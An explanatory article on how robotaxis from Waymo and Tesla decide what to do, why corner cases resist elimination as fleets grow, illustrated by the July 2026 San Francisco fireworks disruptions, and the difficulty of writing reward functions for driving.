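# Corner Cases and the Scaling Limits of Self-Driving Cars

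## How a driverless car chooses what to do, and who operates them

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, brakes and accelerates using data from the car's sensors. The most visible self-driving cars in the United States are robotaxis, driverless taxis that passengers hail through a phone app. Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Tesla, the electric-car maker led by Elon Musk, runs a smaller service and also sells driving software to people who own its cars.

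Robotaxis drive through ordinary city traffic every day with nobody at the wheel. They still sometimes fail in situations that human drivers usually handle, such as a school bus stopped with its lights flashing, a lane closed off with cones, a flooded road, or a junction whose traffic lights have lost power. Engineers call these corner cases, meaning situations that the system's design, training or tests did not adequately cover. To understand why they are so hard to eliminate, it helps to know what the software does in routine driving.

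### One left turn

A car at a green light is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, with no green arrow to hold that traffic back. American engineers call this an unprotected left turn. The oncoming drivers have priority, so the car needs a gap, and whether a gap is big enough depends on what other people are about to do.

The software first works out what is around the car. Cameras supply images. Some cars add lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected pulses of laser light, and radar, which uses radio waves to measure both distance and speed. A perception stage turns these measurements into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. In this case the list contains an oncoming van, 80 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second, and a pedestrian standing on the corner.

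A prediction stage then assigns each object several possible futures, each with a probability. The van's indicator is blinking. Its driver may be about to pull into a driveway before the junction, or may have forgotten to cancel the indicator. In the second case, the van will continue straight and reach the junction in four seconds, before the car can finish its five-second turn.

Next comes the planner, the part of the system that chooses the car's path and speed. It generates candidates (go now, stay behind the line, edge forward and wait) and gives each a score. In the textbook version the score is a cost, and the planner takes the candidate whose expected cost is lowest:

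expected cost of a path = sum over futures of (probability of the future × cost of the path in that future)

The car scores each option by adding up penalties for collisions, near misses, broken traffic rules, delay and hard braking. In an invented example, a collision carries 1,000 points, each second of delay carries one point, and waiting for the next gap takes four seconds. Waiting then scores 4 points, while going now scores 1,000 points multiplied by the probability that the van carries straight on. If that probability is 30 per cent, going scores 300, so the car waits. Going scores lower than waiting only if the probability is below 0.4 per cent. If an engineer doubles the penalty for delay, that threshold doubles to 0.8 per cent. The penalties therefore determine how much risk the car accepts to avoid delay, and penalties that work well at one junction can work badly at another. A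 control stage turns the chosen path into steering and braking commands, and the whole process repeats many times a second, so a car that has begun to edge forward can still stop if the pedestrian steps out.

Waymo now uses large trained networks for most of these jobs. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time to produce the list of objects. A second component, built with Google's Gemini, runs in parallel. It is a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures together with text, and it interprets what is happening in the scene. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for example, the lanes next to it may be physically clear, but the model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another street. The model is too slow to control the car moment by moment. A third component uses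 the outputs of the first two to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car. A separate layer of onboard software checks those paths before the car follows them.

Much of the scoring in this design also happens before the car reaches the street. Training in simulation rewards or penalises the driving network's actions, making it more likely to choose those that score higher. Another model, which Waymo calls the Critic, reviews records of real and simulated driving and flags behaviour that needs correcting.

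Tesla goes further and joins the stages into one network, which engineers call end-to-end. King of Computer Media's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving* (2025) summarises a talk on this network by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI software. The inputs are video from seven cameras at 36 frames a second with 30 seconds of history, the car's own motion, a navigation map and sound. By Tesla's count, that makes roughly two billion pieces of input, which the network must reduce to a steering angle and an acceleration. For the left turn, nobody has to define a gap or decide how heavily to penalise a second of delay. Engineers train the network on recorded human driving, measure how far its output differs from what the human did, and use that error to adjust every layer, back to the ones that read the camera images. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end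 AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy wrote that the "gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". The system still uses a score, but much of the scoring now happens during training instead of in the planner, and it rewards driving that resembles a human's.

The two designs are more similar than the companies' rhetoric suggests. Waymo also lets training errors flow through its whole model, and Tesla's network also produces intermediate results that engineers can inspect, such as a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene. But Waymo keeps an explicit list of objects and an independent check on every path while the car is driving, and presents both as essential.

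### Who is driving

It matters, legally and in practice, whether a human or the car has to catch a mistake. The engineering society SAE International sorts vehicles into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers and brakes while a human watches the road and remains responsible. Tesla's product for owners, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD (Supervised), is Level 2 despite its name. At Level 3, the system drives but a human must take over on request. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* names Mercedes' Drive Pilot, which may run only on certain roads in California and Nevada, as the only Level 3 system available to American consumers. At Levels 4 and 5, the car has an automated driving system, hardware and software that do the whole driving task without a human driver. Level 4 cars, which include robotaxis, can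 drive themselves only under stated conditions, while Level 5 cars can do so anywhere.

If an owner's Tesla pulls out in front of the van, the owner was supposed to brake. A robotaxi passenger has no duty to watch the road and often no way to intervene, and the company running the car is responsible for its driving, though the details of liability vary by state. A level of automation describes this division of responsibility and is little guide to how well the software drives. When Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin, it moved the supervising employee from the driver's seat to the passenger seat. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* explains that this change alone put the service at a higher level of automation and brought new crash-reporting duties.

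A driverless car company has to limit its cars to an operating domain, which is the set of places, roads, weather and times in which the system may drive. For example, Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that when Waymo began freeway rides, it said its cars would hold to about 65 miles per hour and might keep to surface streets in heavy rain. The car must also be able to stop safely when it cannot continue, which standards call reaching a minimal risk condition. According to Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích* (2026), Texas has since May 2026 authorised commercial driverless cars only if they can do this. The car also needs human help when it cannot work out what to do. In remote assistance, a distant person answers the car's query or suggests a path while the car keeps driving itself. In remote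 driving, that person steers and brakes directly.

Three public bodies appear often in the history of these cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and can force a recall, but it does not approve cars in advance. Abraham (2026) explains in *Tesla’s Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin* that carmakers certify their own compliance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses driverless cars on the state's roads and can restrict or suspend them.

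### Lidar and maps, or cameras alone

Waymo's cars carry lidar, radar and cameras because each has different strengths, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar measures the shape of the scene precisely, cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog or dust that would blind a camera. If one sensor performs poorly, the others still sense the road.

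The cars also carry a detailed map made in advance. At the left turn, the map can show where the lanes and stop line are before the sensors detect them. Waymo says this frees the onboard computer to process whatever is moving or new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign, and that the map helps most in poor visibility and on complicated roads.

Waymo objects to using a single network because engineers cannot easily find out why such a network did what it did. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the largest AI models still "hallucinate", producing confident errors, and that a car cannot hit refresh and try again as a chatbot user can. Waymo also rejects Tesla's approach of improving a driver-assistance product until it needs no driver. It calls this "a false summit" because a supervising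 human smooths over awkward moments that a driverless car would have to handle alone.

Tesla's case rests on cost, data and judgement. Cameras are cheap, and Tesla fits them to every car it sells. Its customers' cars supply what Elluswamy called a "Niagara Falls of data", equivalent to 500 years of driving each day, which engineers can search for rare and instructive moments. He also argues that human drivers make value judgements that nobody can write out as rules. In one of his examples, a large puddle lies ahead and the oncoming lane is empty. A strict rule against crossing the line would send the car through the water, but a network trained on human drivers went round it. In another pair of clips, the network distinguished chickens crossing the road from geese loitering beside it.

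A car that needs no detailed map can also enter a new city quickly. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026) reports that Elluswamy told investors he expects the time to launch in a new city to keep falling towards zero. He said the fleet's record disproves the view of "so-called experts" that lidar, radar and detailed maps are necessary: "You can have safe, comfortable and affordable autonomy with just cameras."

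Neither company's mileage settles the argument over sensors. Waymo's 200 million miles show that a car with three kinds of sensor and a map can drive without a human, but not that cameras alone would have failed, because no camera-only fleet has driven anything like that distance. Tesla's claim in July 2026 rested on 380,000 miles. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026), relaying an analysis by the news site Electrek, describes its driverless rides as mostly slow, confined to limited areas and off the highways, where sensor choice probably matters least. Evidence from Tesla customers' cars is more awkward for the company. NHTSA is investigating how FSD copes with sun glare, fog and airborne dust, and has looked at nine crashes so far. In several of them, Land Line reports, the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Those cars had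 a human at the wheel and ran various versions of the software, so the finding does not directly apply to the taxis, but Waymo says it carries radar for exactly these conditions.

Tesla's argument about how fast it can expand has also weakened a little. Waymo's head of expansion, Franklin Trujillo, says that software developed in one city increasingly works in the next without retraining.

### The fleets at the end of 2026

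Trujillo's remarks appeared in The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a reprint of a New York Times report from August 2026. According to the report, Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars, up from about 700 early in 2025, and provided about 500,000 paid trips a week in 15 metropolitan areas. InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*, from November, and UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, from early December, both give over 500,000 weekly trips in 15 cities. Waymo first announced that number of trips earlier in the year, so it is best treated as a minimum.

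Most of the fleet is in three metropolitan areas. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates for 1 September of more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Together these make up about two thirds of the fleet, while San Antonio and Denver have a few dozen cars each. (Herger counts 13 metropolitan areas with a commercial driverless service, whereas the August report counted 15 in which Waymo had cars.) Rides are even more concentrated. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state data to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. If the national weekly figure was near 500,000, California accounted for about 70 per cent of rides.

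In late October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Waymo was still expanding its service area, with new coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area. In November, Waymo lost the use of California's freeways and suspended freeway rides in other states too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

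Tesla's numbers need more care, because the company runs three different things under related names.

FSD (Supervised) is by far the largest deployment, and a human driver is always responsible for it. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports 1.28 million active subscriptions. Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language record of the next quarter's investor call, gives 1.5 million paying users worldwide.

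Tesla's taxi service, Robotaxi, opened in Austin in June 2025 with Model Y cars and a Tesla employee in each. Tesla's count of miles with no employee aboard starts on 22 January 2026 and had reached 3.1 million by 18 October, eight times the July figure. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) attributes about two thirds of the total to Austin and the rest to Dallas, Houston, Orlando, Tampa and Miami. Tesla offers rides with no employee in the car in all six cities. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) notes that a safety driver still sits at the wheel in the San Francisco Bay Area, as the rules require, so rides there do not count as driverless.

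The Cybercab is a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals that Tesla built for its taxi service. It began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026, with nobody else inside. The next day, NHTSA opened an audit into whether Tesla had correctly certified it under standards written for cars with ordinary controls. By 25 October, the Texas register listed 970 Tesla robotaxis, 463 of them Cybercabs. Tesla also tests Cybercabs elsewhere with a driver on board and driver assistance switched on, so not every Cybercab is driverless.

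In *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Kothari cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 Tesla robotaxis in early December and reports that Cybercabs were running in Austin and Dallas and due in Miami within days. The ten million miles are Tesla's own claim, and the company did not say whether they include supervised driving. In late October, Tesla's counter of driverless miles stood at 3.6 million and was rising by about half a million a week. At that pace it would have reached roughly 6.5 million by the day of the announcement, so either the fleet's mileage grew very fast in November or the ten million includes miles that the counter left out.

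## What a corner case is, and why larger fleets meet more of them

A fleet that drives more miles encounters more situations that its engineers did not prepare it for. How much this matters depends on how many kinds of these situations exist and whether a fix for one kind also works for similar kinds. People disagree about both, partly because they use "corner case" to mean several different things.

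### Four situations that share one name

The simplest corner case is an object that the software has never encountered. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he gives the example of a stop sign that tells drivers to yield to crossing jet fighters, which he has seen at naval air stations. His earlier blog post, *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), describes a test car in Australia whose software estimated an animal's distance by assuming that its feet were on the ground. Software can make this estimate using the point where the animal touches the road in the camera image, but a kangaroo in mid-hop has no such point.

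In many corner cases, every object is familiar and only the combination is new. Koopman compares two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on an ordinary stop sign, and the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. In the other, a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, and the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. The right behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground. The online essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* points out that combinations also multiply quickly. If 20 features of a scene can each be present or absent, there are more than a million possible scenes, and every further feature doubles the number. Most of these scenes are harmless, but there are too many to test them all.

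In other cases two rules conflict. A police officer waves traffic through a red light, or, as in Elluswamy's puddle example, the car can avoid deep water only by crossing a line it is supposed to stay behind. Everything in such a scene may be familiar. Koopman does not list these conflicts separately, but they need a different remedy. More pictures of puddles will help the software recognise puddles, but will not teach it when to cross the line. Somebody has to supply the order of priority between the rules, either by writing it down or by giving the software human drivers to copy.

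Finally, some situations that are common on the street are rare in the training data. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, though anyone walking through a city sees such people every week. The developers had apparently not trained the system in rain or near construction sites, where people wear yellow.

Koopman therefore defines the term by the training data, so a situation counts if the data contain too little of it, however common it is in the world. He also claims that every mistake a driverless car makes is by definition one of these cases, unless some equipment is defective. That claim is too broad, because an engineer can write a bad rule or set a penalty badly for a situation that the data cover well. Koopman himself notes that extra training sometimes fails to fix a fault. A definition that includes design and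 tests as well as training avoids the problem.

*Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) offers a more formal classification. A "corner case" is a combination of ordinary conditions, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. An "edge case" is a rare situation that needs specific design attention. It can be a wholly unexpected event, such as a unique road sign, or something a human would hardly notice, such as a light haze that defeats the cameras. An unusual combination of conditions also qualifies, but only if it makes the system behave in a new way. Few people outside engineering distinguish between the two terms. More usefully, the paper treats edge cases as specific to a particular system at a particular time. A situation stops being an edge case once engineers have dealt with it, and a move to another city or season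 can introduce new ones.

The 2020 post also divides corner cases by which part of the system fails. Some are hard to perceive, such as a yellow shape by the road that may be a person or a loose tarpaulin. Others are hard to plan for even when the car perceives everything correctly, such as the left turn across traffic. A test programme can cover one group well and miss the other, so the post suggests measuring each separately.

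### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part of a car works as intended but the design is not good enough. Engineers who follow the standard sort driving situations by whether they know about the situation and whether the car behaves safely in it.

A red light on a clear day is known and safe. A pattern of cones that engineers have seen the car misread is known and unsafe, so they must improve the system or keep the car away from such places. Kangaroos were an unknown and unsafe case until someone took the car to Australia. The car may also safely handle many odd situations that nobody has recorded, and these are unknown and safe. Engineers must find the unknown unsafe situations, then fix or avoid each one.

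This suits driver assistance well. If a system prevents nine out of ten crashes that a careless driver would have caused, the tenth would have happened without the system anyway. A driverless car has to handle nearly everything itself, so undiscovered situations matter much more, and nobody can count them directly.

### The fireworks of 4 July 2026

On the evening of 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. According to The Star, Waymo had prepared for the crowd. It sent an employee to the city's emergency operations centre, agreed to limit where riders could hail its cars, and had a team that could take manual control of stuck vehicles. Reports of stalled Waymos still reached the centre more than two hours before the show began. Several cars ran out of battery power, and tow trucks could not get through the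 traffic to reach them. According to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*, some removals took three to four hours.

Counts of the stranded cars vary. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports "dozens" in the Presidio, the large park beside the bridge, and quotes a witness who saw about 20. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports more than 30 in the only parking area for the show.

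In one of several different failures that night, a Waymo broke down at Lake and Arguello streets and others lined up behind it instead of driving round, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). A long queue of human drivers formed behind them, slowly realised that the Waymos were not going to move, and overtook them one by one. Every object in the scene was familiar, but drivers should usually wait behind a stationary car in a traffic jam, and only the context showed that this one was not going to move.

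Elsewhere, a man ran into the road in front of a Waymo carrying two passengers, set down a firework and lit it. The car drove forward and the firework exploded underneath. Another Waymo, which was empty, caught fire after driving over a firework. Nobody was hurt in either incident. The software may well have had little experience of small burning objects on the road, but fireworks were familiar in San Francisco, where SFist wrote of the "usual barrage of illegal fireworks". The batteries went flat because the cars spent far longer in traffic than whoever scheduled their charging had allowed for, which is not a perception or planning problem in the ordinary sense.

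Waymo could have foreseen much of this. The date of the show was public, and a power cut the previous December had already stopped nearly 1,600 of its cars for at least two minutes. At a public hearing in March, the president of the firefighters' union, Sam Gebler, said of Waymos travelling in a line that "if the first one doesn't know what to do, the rest turn into paperweights". Something close to this happened at Lake and Arguello four months later. By then, a blocked queue of Waymos was a known and unsafe scenario in the terms of ISO 21448.

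Waymo had some grounds for treating large crowds as known and safe. In a statement quoted in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026), it pointed out that it had served the Super Bowl, World Cup matches and the NBA All-Star Weekend in the city. The July 4th crowd also produced worse traffic than usual. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports an email in which Uber told the city's supervisors that 66 per cent of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or less at 9 pm. Uber called this twice as bad as on the busy Saturday of the previous autumn's air show. Uber competes with Waymo and blamed it for blocking key roads, but its figures also show how extreme the conditions were. The closure of the bridge made matters worse, and many people lost phone service. Rafael Mandelman, president of the Board of Supervisors,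 wants the state to consider banning Waymos from the streets during major events, but even he described the stalled cars as only one part of a "stew of bad things".

So the night counts as a corner case because Waymo's preparation did not adequately cover it, although such an event could have been expected. Matthew Raifman, who studies driverless cars at the University of California, Berkeley, told the New York Times, in the report that The Star reprinted, that tens of thousands of people converging on a marathon or a festival is a normal weekend in a big city. He said some of these situations are "edge cases for autonomous vehicles, but not necessarily edge cases for transportation".

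### Emergency scenes and the dispute over the term

Four days after the fireworks, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless cars. His letter, which NHTSA (2026) published in full, described "a clear pattern" of such cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison pointed out that a human driver who gets in the way of emergency crews can be fined or even jailed. "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases,'" he wrote, and he called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency".

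ISO 21448 uses that same phrase for a weakness in a design that works as intended. Morrison may not have had the standard in mind, but his wording puts emergency scenes among the situations that developers know about and have not made safe. The letter asked developers to explain their solutions at meetings that month. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would impose performance standards on operators.

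Waymo knew about emergency scenes. In a November 2024 written comment to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo (2024) stated that it had trained 1,765 of the city's first responders, met regularly with the leaders of the fire and police departments, and changed its software in response to their feedback. Waymo deserves credit for this work, but it also means the company cannot claim that emergency scenes took it by surprise. During the blackout a year later, Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA.

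Waymo and Morrison use the term for different purposes, so they do not flatly contradict each other. Waymo's managers use "edge cases" to mean situations that its cars do not yet handle and that engineers can learn from. Trujillo, its head of expansion, said the aim is to handle them "regardless if we've seen them before". Morrison was rejecting the excuse that a failure matters less because the situation was rare. He is right about emergency scenes, since ambulances and fire engines are out in every large city every day. However, his letter contains no count of incidents and no mileage, so a reader cannot tell how often driverless cars fail at such scenes, or whether the pattern reflects a worsening system or a larger fleet.

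Tech Brew (2026) similarly notes that people in the industry often do not class trouble with school buses as an edge case, because the buses are so common. The ordinary use of the term therefore covers only some of the failures that a city notices.

### What a larger fleet meets

Some corner cases are so rare that a single driver will probably never meet them, but a large fleet can meet them regularly. If a situation arises once in 10 million miles, a person who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet it on average once in about 770 years, while a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would meet it every five weeks.

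Both mileages are assumptions, and the second is probably low for Waymo. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), an opinion piece critical of robotaxis, reports 121 million miles in California over 18 months, or about 1.55 million a week in one state. It also gives an average trip of 3.9 miles, with nearly half of all miles driven without a passenger. If the trip length and share of empty miles hold nationally, a fleet providing 500,000 paid trips a week drives close to 4 million miles in that time and would meet the situation roughly every two and a half weeks.

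Human drivers as a group meet such situations too. A million people driving 13,000 miles a year each would together run into this one 1,300 times a year. Each driver who does improvises alone, some well and some badly. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so if it handles the situation badly, it will probably do so again five weeks later, and keep doing so until engineers fix it. Every car then gets the fix, which no group of human drivers can match.

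The average interval also does not show how encounters cluster. Koopman, Kane and Black warn that a fleet's surprises are not independent of one another. A flood affects every car in the district, and Halloween brings out strangely dressed pedestrians everywhere on the same evening. A company that expects one encounter every five weeks may get none for a year and then 50 in one night. On 4 July, much of the trouble came from so many cars meeting the situation at once, because the stalled cars blocked one another and the tow trucks.

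### Two tails with the same total

Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together turn up regularly. Koopman, who usually says "heavy tail", argues that two tails can look equally bad at first but differ greatly in how much repairs help.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of corner case and each occurs once in 10 million miles. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week then meets a corner case every 10,000 miles on average, or 200 times a week. It would meet them just as often if there were 100,000 kinds and each occurred once in a billion miles, so people riding in the cars could not tell which was true.

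Engineers then find and fix 500 kinds of corner case. In the world with 1,000 kinds, this halves the rate at which the fleet meets unfixed corner cases, to 100 a week. In the world with 100,000 kinds, 99,500 remain, and the rate falls by 0.5 per cent, to 199 a week.

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman used more extreme numbers. He assumed one unsafe surprise per million miles and a billion miles of testing. If the surprises come from 100 kinds, testers meet each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, testers see about 1 per cent of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concluded that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails and then fixing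 it. A car would also need to detect surprises, so that it could stay safe even when it had not learned the right response.

Some corner cases are rarer than others. The 2020 post uses a rule of thumb that the most common 10 per cent of kinds cause 90 per cent of the problems. In the example, those kinds would account for 180 of the 200 weekly encounters. Fixing all of them would cut encounters tenfold, to 20 a week, but each further fix would reduce the number very little. Rapid early progress therefore doesn't show that progress will continue, because it would look much the same with or without a heavy tail of rare kinds.

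The argument is weak where it assumes that each repair removes only one kind of corner case. If engineers teach the software to steer clear of anything burning on the road, they may deal with fireworks, flares and a smouldering mattress together. Suppose each of the 500 repairs also covers 99 related kinds. The repairs then remove 50,000 of the 100,000 kinds, and the heavy tail shrinks by half, as the short one did. Waymo's claim that software developed in one city increasingly works in the next is evidence of such transfer, though it comes from the company itself. The trouble with school buses is evidence against it, because Koopman notes that added training did not cure the fault. He speculates that this is because engineers cannot easily tell which data will remove an unwanted behaviour from a network trained end to end.

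The arithmetic also gives every corner case equal weight, although most may cause nothing worse than an awkward pause. Koopman wants engineers to rank them by risk, since a rare situation that could kill someone deserves more work than a common one that wastes a minute. Even a very long tail of corner cases could do little harm, so counting the kinds of corner case doesn't show how dangerous they are.

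### Estimating what nobody has met yet

Engineers cannot list the situations they have never seen, but they can estimate how often these will turn up. The method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on codebreaking in the Second World War, and ecologists use it to judge how many species their traps have missed. The Good-Turing estimate is:

share of future encounters that will be of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of encounters

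The estimate works because an encounter removed at random from the log stands in for the next one the fleet will meet. In a log of 2,000 encounters, the chance that the removed one is of a kind not found among the other 1,999 is the number of kinds seen only once divided by 2,000. If most of the log consists of kinds seen only once, the next encounter will probably be of a new kind.

The table applies this to the two imaginary tails. It shows the average result if engineers log every encounter, including encounters with kinds of corner case they have already fixed.

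| | 1,000 kinds, each once in 10 million miles | 100,000 kinds, each once in a billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| **After 20 million miles (10 weeks, 2,000 encounters)** | | |
| Kinds seen | 865 | 1,980 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | 271 | 1,960 |
| Estimated share of encounters still to come from new kinds | 14% | 98% |
| **After 100 million miles (50 weeks, 10,000 encounters)** | | |
| Kinds seen | 1,000 | 9,516 |
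| Kinds seen exactly once | fewer than 1 | 9,048 |
| Estimated share of encounters still to come from new kinds | almost 0% | 90% |

After ten weeks, engineers facing the heavy tail have found more than twice as many kinds of corner case as those facing the short one. A company that published only the number of corner cases it had found and repaired would therefore look better with a heavy tail, even though its situation would be worse. Repeats distinguish the two situations, because engineers facing a short tail soon keep meeting cases they recognise, while those facing a heavy one still find almost everything new even after a year.

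The 2020 post recommends a closely related measure, the rate at which surprises arrive, but cautions that a fleet may go a million miles without meeting a new kind of surprise and still have many left to meet. If a fleet met new kinds at an average rate of three per million miles, it would still have a 5 per cent chance of meeting none in a million miles. At 2 million miles a week, it would meet an average of six new kinds every week.

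### A falling rate and a rising count

Responding to critics, Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp told the New York Times that the rate of edge cases was falling as the company expands and that those that occur "inform ongoing improvements". She gave no figures. The claim may well be true and still be consistent with all the complaints from San Francisco's officials. The number of edge cases is the rate multiplied by the miles driven, so it can still rise if mileage grows faster than the rate falls.

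Waymo's fleet grew from about 700 cars to nearly 4,000. If each car drove 500 miles a week and met one corner case per 10,000 miles, the smaller fleet would meet 35 a week. If engineers then halved the rate to one per 20,000 miles, the larger fleet would meet about 100 a week at the same mileage per car. The weekly number would fall only if the rate fell by more than 82 per cent.

For someone deciding whether to take a Waymo home, the rate per mile is the relevant figure, since that person is making one trip. A fire chief cares about how many streets are blocked in the city this week, and if that number has tripled, a better rate per mile doesn't help much.

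Public data cannot confirm or refute Karp's claim. Waymo issued three recalls between December 2025 and August 2026, as many as in the previous 22 months, so recalls came between two and three times as often while the fleet grew more than fivefold. But one recall covers every affected car, and its timing depends on decisions by the company and the regulator. Karp described the recent ones as proactive. Crash counts are no better a guide, because they don't account for mileage and include crashes that may not have involved a corner case. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found 69 reported Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October. In 82 of the 2026 crashes, the Waymo was standing still.

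Even a properly measured fall in the rate would not settle Koopman's question, because the rate also falls at first under a heavy tail, as engineers fix the most common kinds. To tell the two tails apart, someone would need the miles driven and a log of every encounter with its kind, date, place and software version. They could then check whether the share of encounters from kinds seen only once shrinks towards zero as the miles build up, or stays high.

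Such a log is hard to keep accurately. Engineers have to decide which encounters count as the same kind, and if the categories are narrow enough, every encounter is unique. They would have to enter the 4 July crowd as one event, because 30 cars stuck in one car park would otherwise count as 30 repeats and make the log look more reassuring than it should. The cars' requests for help are also an incomplete record, because a car that has not detected a problem sends no request. Koopman told the New York Times that the technology "struggles to know when it's in a novel situation". People would therefore also have to review ordinary driving for mistakes that happened to do no harm.

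Only Waymo could keep a log like this. Hatlestad writes that the company reports stoppages to the state's public utilities commission but keeps confidential how long they last and where its cars stop away from the kerb. After the December blackout, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, told the commission that the city's records could not fully show how driverless cars had affected its emergency response.

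## Why a reward function for driving is hard to write

Once engineers have found a corner case, they still have to decide what the car should have done and express that decision in a form the software can use. They usually write a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour with a number the software tries to maximise. The planner's cost in the left-turn example is a reward with the sign reversed, so engineers meet much the same difficulties with hand-written planners as with software that learns.

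### Turning a drive into one number

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the standard definition. At each step the car is in a state s (its position and speed, the road, the other traffic), takes an action a, such as braking, and ends up in a new state s′. The reward function R converts these into a number, and the score of a whole drive is the sum:

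G(drive) = sum over steps of R(s, a, s′)

A policy is the car's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest average score over all the drives it might lead to. If the reward function gives high scores to bad driving, better training makes the car more likely to drive badly.

On a good drive, the car makes progress, hits nothing, obeys the law, saves fuel, keeps its passengers comfortable and does no harm to people outside it. Each of these has to be measured separately, and even progress is hard to score. Suppose the reward is the share of the route completed. A taxi that always drops its passenger off halfway then scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second. Legality is harder still, because breaking the law can lead to fines,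 hours in court and occasionally jail, and the designer has to put all of these on the same scale as the discomfort of a bumpy ride.

The right reward also depends on whose interests count. Passengers, cyclists, residents, regulators and the taxi company want different things from the same car, and the balance between these interests can vary by region.

There is also no accepted way to judge whether one reward function serves these people better than another. In practice, designers train a car, watch it drive and adjust the reward until they like what they see. Knox and colleagues learned how eight published reward functions were designed, and all eight involved some trial and error. This method fits the reward to the situations the designers watched, which by definition leave out most corner cases.

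### Rewarding habits instead of outcomes

Much of a drive's value comes at the end, when the passenger arrives. A system rewarded only then may take a very long time to learn which of its thousands of earlier actions helped. Designers therefore add small rewards along the way for behavior that usually accompanies good driving, which is called reward shaping.

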